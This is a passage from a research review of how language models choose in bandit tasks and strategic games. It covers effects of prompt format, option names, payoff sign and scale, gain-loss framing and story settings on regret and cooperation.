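On the three-route network, more drivers took the bridge when they were shown lists instead of transcripts. The same was true of showing regrets instead of payoffs, and of showing a driver's own routes instead of everyone's. These differences held in every matched pair. The figure of 17.5 may be slightly off, because the three route averages for that version add up to 18.4 drivers. Although lists brought the drivers closer to equilibrium, their payoffs were generally lower than with transcripts, because the equilibrium itself is bad for them.

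On both networks, drivers also switched routes less often with lists, and less often when they saw only their own routes. Showing regrets greatly reduced switching on the three-route network, where the regrets favor the bridge, but had no consistent effect on the two-route network, where neither route is better in equilibrium.

In a 2009 laboratory experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, an average of 14.8 out of 18 people took the bridge. Goodyear and colleagues simulated Hedge, which averaged 13.9. With the best three lists, GPT-4o was closer to equilibrium than either. This doesn't mean that it learns better than Hedge, because the bridge is always the best route and Hedge would have moved to it sooner with a higher learning rate.

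The experiment also doesn't show why transcripts do worse, because they are longer than lists and also contain the model's earlier reasoning. In a small sample of replies, Goodyear and colleagues observed that drivers with transcripts often considered only the last round, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They tested only GPT-4o and suggest testing reasoning models next.

### Taking the record out of the prompt

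A more drastic option is to remove past results from the prompt. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studies an agent that chooses which candidates to test next. When the agent could learn about earlier results only through a statistical tool, it chose candidates about as uncertain as those Thompson sampling would choose. With the results in its prompt, it stayed closer to candidates it had already tested, which resembles Gemma 2's frequency bias, its tendency to repeat the action that appeared most often in its prompt. The effect on performance was mixed across datasets. Staying close to earlier candidates may help when the best ones are nearby but hurt when a wider search is necessary.

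*Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) compares six memory conditions for an agent that searches for investment factors, including no memory, full memory and a shuffled record. None of its ten statistical tests found a difference. An "oracle" memory didn't help either, which suggests that success in this setup depends little on memory. The result may therefore not carry over to tasks where memory matters.

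### Stated odds and observed outcomes

A prompt can also list 20 past payoffs from an option and leave the model to estimate the odds, instead of stating that the option pays 5,000 with probability 0.8. People often choose differently in the two cases, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. They tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from outcomes, but not when they read the odds.

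*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tests 20 language models for a similar effect. The paper calls it the *description-history gap*, because the models read a ready-made record instead of gathering their own. The experiment uses three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses of the same size.

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs | Wrong option ahead after 20 outcomes | After 100 |
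|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33 and 32.64 | 46% | 47% |
| 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | 9% | under 1% |
| 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 41% | 34% |

The last two columns show the chance that the option with the lower expected payoff has the higher average payoff in the history, if the program samples the two options independently.

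Each model answered 324 questions ten times each. The questions covered the described gambles and several sampled histories, with the options in both orders and three response formats: a letter alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. For comparison, 360 people answered six questions each, and a calculated *risk-neutral* player always chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

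The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices that had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the risk-neutral player's. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models, had correlations below 0.5. People's choices had almost no correlation with the risk-neutral player's, at 0.14, but the gambles were chosen to bring out human departures from expected payoffs. No frontier model's choices closely resembled people's, and the highest correlation with them was Claude Haiku 4.5's, at 0.42.

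Open models showed a similar split. In matched pairs such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical version, the model trained for mathematical reasoning was much closer to the risk-neutral player.

When histories of past outcomes replaced stated odds, every frontier model's choices moved further from those of a risk-neutral player. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Most open reasoning models, especially the smaller ones, also changed a lot, so reasoning training doesn't reliably remove the difference between the two formats. People's choices moved closer to those of the risk-neutral player.

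To describe these changes, Ge and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability of choosing option A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)]))

Here u is an option's value, adjusted for the player's attitude to risk and any distortion of the odds, and β measures how decisive the player is. If β is near 0, the player chooses almost at random. The table gives β for gambles with gains. The fitting procedure allowed values from 0.01 to 1,000.

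| Player | Stated odds | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 147 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 2.6 |
| People | 96 | 7 |

Claude Haiku's parameters imply that when one option's value is 0.02 higher, the model chooses that option 99% of the time from stated odds and 52% of the time from histories. However, the parameters are unstable. GPT-4.1's β for losses rises from 0.01 with stated odds to 39 with histories, the opposite direction from Claude Haiku's, and Ge and colleagues advise against treating the values as precise.

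Prompt length doesn't seem to cause the gap. The frontier conversational models were further from the risk-neutral player with 20 outcomes than with 100.

#### Consistency

Ge and colleagues also measured whether changes that shouldn't matter affected the choices. For the order of the options and the type of explanation, the score is 1 minus the average difference between the highest and lowest rates of choosing the same option. If a model chooses a gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its order score for that question is 0.5. For gains and losses, the score is

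1 − the average of |P(A with gains) − (1 − P(A with losses))|

so a player is fully consistent if it reverses its preference when gains become losses.

The frontier reasoning models scored high on all three measures and were almost unaffected by order. The conversational models were sensitive to all three changes. People scored much closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational models for order and for gains and losses.

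People's high scores are less impressive than they look. A player who chooses at random picks every option half the time and therefore scores a perfect 1 on all three measures. Ge and colleagues treat the participants as a single player, so evenly divided opinions also look consistent. The gain-loss score has another weakness, because someone who takes the certain gain of 3,500 but gambles to avoid the certain loss of 3,500 reverses as required but chooses the lower expected payoff both times. Gains and losses also differ in their actual payoffs, so this comparison involves more than a change in wording.

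Asking for one sentence of explanation moved most conversational models towards the risk-neutral player, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Both requests moved Claude Haiku away from that player instead. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. Ge and colleagues asked for the letter "plus" an explanation, and a model that writes the letter first can't base its choice on the explanation that follows. They didn't test the two orders separately.

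#### What the comparison can support

Three pairs of gambles are very few, and the histories don't always present the same choice as the descriptions. In the first pair, the expected payoffs differ by only 0.36, but the averages in two histories of 100 outcomes typically differ by about 5, and the worse option has the higher average nearly as often as the better one. If the benchmark for histories uses the true odds, even a model that read the histories perfectly would often disagree with it. GPT-5.1 stayed close to the benchmark, so Ge and colleagues probably calculated it from the payoffs shown. In that case, part of the measured gap could arise because the histories and descriptions present different choices.

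The risk-neutral benchmark is also debatable. It suits a repeated task whose stated goal is the highest total, but Ge and colleagues ask for a single choice and state no goal. A player who values money in proportion to its square root would rate an 80% chance of 5,000 at 0.8 × √5,000 = 56.6 and a certain 3,500 at √3,500 = 59.2, and would reasonably take the certain payment. Unlike regret, the correlations also don't account for how much a wrong choice lowers the expected payoff, which is 0.36 in the first pair and 500 in the second.

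Six of the 20 models are intermediate training versions of Olmo 3, so the 20 are not independent cases. The split between reasoning and conversational models is clear on these gambles, but it needs testing on a wider set.

### Learning from one's own choices

Ge and colleagues' models read a finished record and choose once. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, let models build up a record over 100 rounds. They tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 110 people for comparison, on four choices between two options:

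1. Option A always pays 0. Option B pays 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10.
2. Option A always pays 0. Option B loses 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise pays 10.
3. Option A pays 6 and option B pays 8 in the same half of the rounds. Both pay 0 in the rest.
4. Option A pays 6 in half of the rounds, and option B pays 9 in the other half. Each pays 0 when the other pays.

Players had full-information feedback, as in a ready-made history, but they saw the outcomes one at a time and the record included their own choices. Horowitz and Plonsky presented this record either as an ordinary chat transcript or in prompts that restated all choices and payoffs every round. The table shows expected regret over 100 rounds, calculated from their choice rates.

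| Player | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, list restated | 7.4 | 8.4 | 4 | 58.5 |
| Gemini, chat | 8.5 | 8.6 | 33 | 75 |
| GPT-4o mini, list restated | 9.0 | 6.7 | 23 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 8.2 | 5.1 | 41 | 73.5 |
| People | 7.1 | 7.2 | 9 | 52.5 |

Restating the list reduced regret for both models in tasks 3 and 4, most clearly in task 3. Results in tasks 1 and 2 were mixed, and GPT-4o mini did worse with the restated list in both of those tasks.

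All the players favoured the option that usually paid more in tasks 1 and 2, although the rare outcome made it the worse choice on average. The models mostly chose whichever option had paid more in the previous round. This suggests a simpler cause than the human tendency to give rare events too little weight, which the pattern resembles. The rule matched between 78% and 91% of the models' choices on average, depending on the model and format, compared with 67% for people. In task 1, this rule would lead to option B after 90% of rounds, and GPT-4o mini with the restated list chose B exactly 90% of the time.

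The models left option B immediately after a loss of 10 and had mostly returned to it one round later. People's choices depended on outcomes from further back. People were least sensitive to a rare outcome three rounds after it happened, and then became more sensitive again, as if they expected it to recur. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people searching for patterns in the outcomes.

The lowest regret in task 2 came from staying after a positive payoff and switching after any other, a rule that has little to do with the odds. With the chat transcript, 92% of GPT-4o mini's choices fitted this rule. Option A never pays more than 0 and option B usually loses 1, so a player who follows the rule alternates most of the time and gets the better option about half the time. Players who chose whichever option had won the last round got it less often.

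Both models came out in 2024 and had to answer with a single character, so they couldn't write out any calculation. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people, but not language models, would detect a real pattern such as alternation. Park and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 detected such a pattern when it had the full list and could reason before answering. Copying the last winner may therefore be particular to small models that answer immediately, and the experiment doesn't show whether current reasoning models do it too.

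## Option names, gains and losses, and the size of payoffs

A language model receives the names of its options, which a bandit algorithm never does. It also receives payoffs as numbers, and it may associate their sign and size with other text.

Austin and colleagues measured the effect of names in about the easiest bandit possible. In the main version, three options pay exactly 75, 50 and 25 points every time, and a run lasts ten rounds, so UCB1's normalised regret is 0.15 and random choice averages 0.5. The options have one of four kinds of name:

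- random strings
- words of praise or dislike, such as "phenomenal" and "repulsive"
- ranks, from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward"
- names that suggest a value to anyone with ordinary knowledge, such as types of land for a farmer or garments for a particular climate

With helpful names, the best option has the most attractive name. The misleading version swaps the names of the best and worst options. The table gives normalised regret, averaged over ten runs, first with helpful names and then with misleading ones.

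| Task and names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bandit, random strings | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Plain bandit, praise and dislike | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Plain bandit, ranks | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.27 |
| Farm, types of land | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Clothing, random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
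| Clothing, ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Clothing, garments | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |

When the options had random strings as names, Qwen3 and Gemini matched UCB1. When the names were misleading ranks in the plain bandit, Qwen3 tried only 1.7 of the three options on average, and its regret rose to 0.79. OLMo scored 1.00 in the clothing task because in all ten runs it chose "Highest Reward" ten times in a row and got 25 points each time.

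OLMo explores little even when the option names give no hint. With random strings as names, it scores 0.47, close to the score of a player who picks an option blindly and stays with it. The names mainly determine which option OLMo settles on.

Gemini seems much harder to mislead, but Austin and colleagues set no limit on its reasoning, while they limited Qwen3 and OLMo to 150 tokens, roughly 100 words. We therefore can't tell whether Gemini explores better or just had time to work the problem out. Ten runs are also too few for small differences to mean much, though luck can't plausibly explain a change from 0.00 to 0.79.

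### When it is reasonable to trust a name

Austin and colleagues count any influence of option names as a departure from reward-driven play. However, starting with an option called "Highest Reward" adds no regret, because trying each option once gives the same regret in any order.

The names can even save a round. Suppose a player tries "Highest Reward", then "Intermediate Reward", and tries the third option only if the second paid more than the first. Its normalised regret is 0.05 with helpful ranks and 0.15 with misleading ones, so it never does worse than UCB1. (This works because the experiment only ever swaps the top and bottom names.)

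Qwen3's scores of 0.00 and 0.79 are better on average than this player's only if the ranks are right more than about 93% of the time. They might well be that reliable outside a laboratory, and nothing in the standard prompt indicates that the names are arbitrary. A payoff of 25 doesn't contradict the name "Highest Reward", since the player doesn't know what the other options pay. A player who never checks them therefore takes a risk but isn't ignoring evidence.

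A fairer test of irrationality is what happens when the prompt warns that names may be misleading and may not correlate with reward. Austin and colleagues tried this warning alone and together with an instruction to explore. These are some of the results with misleading names:

| Model, task and names | No warning | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, plain bandit, ranks | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
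| Qwen3, farm, types of land | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, clothing, ranks | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Gemini, clothing, garments | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The warning usually helped, but OLMo still chose the worst option most of the time, which is hard to defend because the warning gave it an explicit reason to check. Adding the instruction made all three models try nearly every option, but it removes the decision the experiment is meant to test. Both additions usually raised regret when the names were helpful. In the plain bandit with helpful ranks, Qwen3's regret rose from 0.00 to 0.07 with the warning and to 0.17 with both.

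Relying on an option's name after results contradict it is a clearer fault. Austin and colleagues give an example in which Gemini chooses shirts for a user in a cold climate. A flannel shirt has earned 25 points and a midweight T-shirt 50. Gemini has never tried the tank top, which would earn 75, and dismisses it in its reasoning as unsuitable for the cold. In the next round, Gemini returns to the flannel shirt, reasoning that a shirt so well suited to the climate may be better than its results so far. But the flannel shirt's low reward was evidence that suitability for the climate is a poor guide to reward in this task, which made the tank top worth trying.

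### Negative rewards

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every payoff, making them −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change the regret from any choice, but the models explored much more. With misleading ranks, Qwen3's regret in the plain bandit fell from 0.79 to 0.17. In the clothing task, OLMo's fell from 1.00 to 0.38, and it tried an average of 2.5 options instead of one. The extra exploration slightly raised regret when the names were helpful.

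Austin and colleagues suggest that models expect rewards to be on a certain scale because of the text they learned from. A simple rule, assuming that an untried option is worth 0, would have the same effect. A player who follows it will stay with an option that returns 25 and leave one that returns −25. The rule predicts a sudden change in switching at zero. When the experimenters fixed the first choice and its payoff, Qwen3 and OLMo did become much more likely to switch once the payoff fell below zero. The prompt may encourage the rule because it gives an observed mean for each option. If it shows 0 for an untried option, the model only has to compare the means in the prompt.

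### Payoffs judged by comparison

A payoff can also look good or bad depending on another option's payoff in the same round. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested for this effect in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, using five bandit tasks from research on people.

In these tasks the options come in fixed groups, mostly pairs. For example, A might pay 15 and B 20, while C pays 30 and D 35. During training, the model chooses between A and B or between C and D, and sees both payoffs each time. A transfer test then offers every combination, without feedback. When the choice is between B and C, C pays 10 more, so it is the right answer. A player with *relative value bias* gives too much weight to the fact that B always paid more than A in training, while C always paid less than D.

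Hayes and colleagues describe this with a formula for the value that a player assigns to a payoff:

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value is the payoff's position, from 0 to 1, in the range of all payoffs seen so far. The relative value is its position in the range of that round's payoffs. In the example, B has an absolute value of 0.25 and a relative value of 1. For C they are 0.75 and 0. The player correctly prefers C if ω is 0, but prefers B if ω is above 1/3.

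Each model played every task 30 times with each of two prompts. One prompt listed the payoffs neutrally, and the other also compared the payoffs in each round, without giving the model any new information. The comparisons raised average accuracy in training from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1% to 73.4%.

In one task, a perfect player would choose the option with the higher relative value in 62.5% of transfer choices. The models did so 72.1% of the time with the neutral prompt and 92.6% with the comparisons. Random mistakes would have moved the rate towards 50%, so they can't explain the excess. The bias was statistically significant in two of the five tasks with the neutral prompt and in four with the comparisons.

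Relative values do little harm in an ordinary bandit, where the same options are available in every round, because the best option is also best by comparison. They lead to worse choices when the set of options changes. A study that measures regret only on a fixed set can therefore miss the bias.

All four models date from 2023 and early 2024 and had to answer without explaining their choice, so it is unknown whether current reasoning models have the same bias. Hayes and colleagues found preliminary signs of relative values inside a model that had only learned to predict text, so later training for conversation is probably not the only cause of the bias.

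### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

In game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes no best response and no equilibrium. Experimenters can therefore predict that a player who cares only about the total should behave exactly the same when payoffs are in hundredths of a point instead of points.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested the effect of payoff size with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are penalties. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Each of five current models played against a copy of itself in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games. Each player's prompt also described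 that player as cooperative or selfish.

The last two columns of the table give the effect of this description in percentage points, calculated as the cooperation rate of "cooperative" players minus that of "selfish" players.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Effect when no penalty exceeds 1 | Effect at larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22 | +21 |
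| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44 | −30 |

Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and checked how often the gap was as wide as in the real data. The p-value was 0.0025 for Claude and 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles, for the other four models. Grok and GPT cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Most of the change came at the smaller scales, and going from ordinary to very large penalties had no consistent effect.

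The payoff scale affects regret as well as cooperation. With the original penalties, a player who cooperates receives a penalty 2 larger than if it had defected when the other player cooperates, and 4 larger when the other player defects. Grok's external regret per round, divided by the scale, is at most 1.1 at the scale where it cooperates least and at least 1.8 where it cooperates most. Changing the units would therefore make Grok look like a much worse player by this measure, even though pairs that cooperate more receive smaller penalties.

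The prediction of no change assumes that the player cares only about the penalties. A player that also wants to act out its description could reasonably give more weight to the penalties when they are large. The description should then matter less at larger scales, as it does for Qwen, Grok and GPT. But this doesn't explain why the description's effect changes sign for Claude and Gemini, or why all five models cooperate more when they are told they are selfish and the penalties are small. Since the game is set in a police interrogation, some models may take "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police. Han and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including the way models process decimals below 1, but their experiment can't separate these causes.

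Languages are harder to compare because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward, a flaw that Han and colleagues kept from an earlier set of prompts. A difference in cooperation between Chinese and English may come from this contradiction. Comparisons of payoff scales within one language don't have this problem. For every model, the range of cooperation rates across scales was about twice as wide in some languages as in others, and it was widest in English for four of the five models.

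Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs in bandits. Austin and colleagues tried dividing their positive payoffs by 100. In the plain bandit with misleading ranks, this reduced normalised regret from 0.79 to 0.42 for Qwen3 and from 0.79 to 0.54 for OLMo. Qwen3's regret fell less when payoffs had a little noise (0.88 to 0.72). Each condition had only ten runs, so this evidence is much weaker than the prisoner's dilemma results.

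### Renamed actions and altered games

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to changes in action names and payoffs. They changed the names in one version of a game and the payoffs in another. A good player should play the same way when only the names change and adapt when the payoffs change. Their models included Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

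One version of the prisoner's dilemma calls cooperation "stag" and defection "hare" but keeps the original payoffs. The names come from the *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters get the most by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Most of the stronger models played the renamed game much as they had played the original, while Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to adapt to its opponent.

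The altered version uses stag hunt payoffs, so defecting is no longer always best. Many models responded by cooperating more, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained cautious. Their caution isn't necessarily a mistake, because hunting hare is the best response when the other player hunts hare, so two players who both do so have no external regret.

In rock-paper-scissors, renaming the moves so that scissors beats rock and rock beats paper moderately worsened play in several models, especially Mistral Large. Another version keeps the usual names but triples the stakes when rock meets paper. Playing each move a third of the time is then no longer an equilibrium. The new equilibrium is to play scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Although the stakes for scissors haven't changed, players need to choose it more often because paper now wins so much from rock, and scissors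 discourages opponents from playing paper.

Many of the models kept playing each move close to a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues mainly measure points, which don't reveal this mistake when both players make it, because each averages about zero, as they would in equilibrium. The mistake does show up in regret. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, always playing paper would earn an average of 2/3 of a point per round, so a player who also plays each move a third of the time has an expected external regret of about 16 points over the 24 rounds.

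Most of these pairings had only five games, so small differences between models could be due to luck. The failure to adjust to the tripled stakes is more persuasive because it appeared in many models.

### Gain and loss wording

Subtracting 100 from every payoff changes what the player receives, whereas gain and loss wording only changes how the outcomes are described. If 600 people are at risk, a programme that saves 200 for certain is the same as one in which 400 die for certain. People tend to prefer a sure option to a gamble when the outcomes are described as gains, and the gamble when they are described as losses.

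Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used a version of this problem and three similar ones about a fund, a storm and a wildfire. They wrote each problem in both gain and loss wording and turned the models' thinking off. Loss wording lowered the share of safe choices by 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 points (Llama 4 Maverick). Each share comes from 120 choices, so differences between runs can't account for gaps of this size. In two of the four problems, the gamble and the safe option have the same expected outcome, so neither choice has any expected regret, yet the models' preferences depend on the wording.

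The models could also read up to four of seven cards with details about the options. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that most of the details count against the gamble. A small gap may only mean that these details give the model good reason to choose the safe option under either wording.

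The effect of gain or loss wording also depends on the problem. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a decision model called Jev, loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points in the original problem but lowered it by 11 in an edited version. In the auctions studied in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), where players tended to bid too little, loss wording increased the average shortfall from 2.67 to 3.44, while gain wording reduced it slightly, to 2.51.

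Advice is a different kind of task because the model can also answer that it is uncertain. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked seven models about 240 decisions in health, finance, careers and law. They worded each question in two ways, for example as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The answer ("yes", "no" or "uncertain") differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording.

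Zhang, Cui and colleagues measured ordinary variation by giving three of the models 32 of the decisions, three times in each wording, at temperature 0. Repeated answers to the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the rate of difference between wordings fell to 6.7%, about the same as between repeats. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself reduced the rate less, to 22.8%.

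Wording can be a hint, like an option's name, because someone who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it. Stating both probabilities removes this hint and also saves the model a subtraction, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. It also doesn't show which answers are better, because most of the questions omit how much the person values each outcome, which is needed to calculate regret.

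Reasoning models also seem to be affected by whether a choice is framed as a gain or a loss. Ge and colleagues found that such models were highly consistent between gains and losses in simple gambles, but here GPT-5 changed its answer in 33.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%. A likely reason is that a model can calculate the expected value of a gamble with stated payoffs, but not of most of these decisions.

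*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) studied other kinds of wording in moral, medical, legal and personal choices. The models' decisions changed in 28.6% of cases on average. As a control, the questions were also paraphrased with no intended slant. The table gives the range of average rates for three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Change in wording | Decisions changed | Changed by a plain paraphrase |
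|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on particular values | 36% to 47% | 18% to 22% |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 23% to 38% | 16% to 23% |
| More vivid description | 9% to 17% | 11% to 19% |

Vivid wording changed no more decisions than a plain paraphrase did. The other two had a real effect, but the 28.6% figure overstates it because paraphrases alone changed about 18% of decisions. The comparison is also tilted towards a large effect, since Hwang and colleagues designed the new wording to push the model away from its original choice, while a paraphrase pushes in no particular direction. Some of the rewording may also change the facts. In one of their examples, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably treat those two posts differently.

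## Stories and instructions around a game

A prompt for a game usually contains the payoffs, a story about who the players are, and an instruction about what they should aim for. Changing the story or the instruction can turn a model that nearly always defects into one that nearly always cooperates, and it is often hard to tell whether the model has made a mistake.

### Four games in five settings

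In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) combined four games with five stories. Depending on the story, the two players were chief executives, national delegates at a summit, industry leaders choosing an environmental policy, colleagues competing for promotion, or friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played each of the 20 combinations 300 times. Each game had one round, and the model had to answer with a single letter.

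The games rearrange the same four numbers. The table shows the points for one player.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift, or chicken | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In the prisoner's delight, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earns more than defecting. A player does best in the stag hunt by making the same choice as the other player, and in snowdrift by making the opposite choice.

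GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the game. It cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and defected in the other two, as if it compared only the payoffs for mutual cooperation and for exploiting a cooperator. With the story about friends, however, it cooperated in all four games. Llama 2's choices depended on both the game and the story. GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where defecting always scores lower than cooperating.

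Lorè and Heydari also scored how much each game and each story helps to predict a model's choice. Neither had much effect on GPT-3.5's choices: on a scale from 0 to 1, all its scores add up to only 0.05, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for Llama 2. They nevertheless conclude that GPT-3.5 is highly sensitive to the story, because its stories score about four times as much as its games.

Each story sets its own goal as well as its own scene. The chief executive should earn the largest profit for the firm. The friend should choose what is best for the friendship and fits their personal values, measured by "a subjective score in points". In the friends' prisoner's dilemma, a player who takes advantage of a cooperating friend gets 10 points, the highest score, although it is hard to see how this is best for the friendship. If a model's choice doesn't follow the points here, it may just reflect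 the contradiction in the prompt.

### Stories that leave the payoffs out

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, used far more stories. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 6,000 short scenarios on ten topics, set in the real world or an imaginary one and involving allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. They gave it the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and asked it not to state them in the story. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then chose an action in each scenario twice, with the action labels A and B swapped the second time.

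GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral acquaintances 61% and with enemies 44%. Llama's cooperation rate ranged from 26% in sporting events to 75% in 21st-century global politics. These differences were fairly regular, since a simple statistical model given only the topic, the relationship, the type of world and the order of the options predicted 70% to 74% of choices. Whether the world was real or imaginary made almost no difference on average, but sometimes the difference was huge. Between allies in 5th-century global politics, GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of the real-world scenarios and 37% of the imaginary ones.

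Some of these scenarios may not be prisoner's dilemmas. In one, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms. If both choose strict terms, they share a moderate success and a sense of accomplishment. If the Fund alone chooses flexible terms, it gains some short-term influence. A reader could easily prefer the shared success, which would make the game something like a stag hunt, where cooperating can be the best reply. Part of the difference between topics may therefore come from the games Llama wrote.

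Robinson and Burden found just as much variation in scenarios where a model named the prisoner's dilemma in its reasoning. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because models also apply that name to other games. In Lorè and Heydari's experiment, GPT-4 called a stag hunt a classic prisoner's dilemma in one of its explanations.

### Adding the numbers and removing the story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. The outcomes are ranked in words, with accelerating alone as the minister's best and accepting limits alone as the worst. GPT-5.1 wrote and checked the scenarios. Two people who read 30 of them without payoffs agreed on the type of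 game in 26.

Each model played one round against itself. The table shows how often the pair reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff, for five of the models and on average across all 15.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
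| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| All 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Regret would reverse the ranking in the prisoner's dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.5 has the most regret and Grok 4.1 Fast the least.

Cobben and colleagues then added numerical payoffs to the stories. Averaged over 14 models, pairs playing the prisoner's dilemma and chicken reached an equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and the best joint outcome 10.6 points less often. The rate of best joint outcomes fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

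Finally, they removed the story and gave the models 490 prisoner's dilemmas as payoffs only. The models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, 91.2% of the time on average. With a story and no numbers, pairs cooperated in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas, so at most 53% could have ended in mutual defection. The standard deviation for the payoff-only games was 21.8 points, which suggests that a few models still cooperated often.

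A separate test used coordination games, where both players do well if they pick the same option. Pairs matched 85% of the time when payoffs were shown. This rate fell by 10.5 percentage points when the options appeared in random order, so part of their success came from a shared habit of choosing the first option.

### Inconsistent play or different stakes

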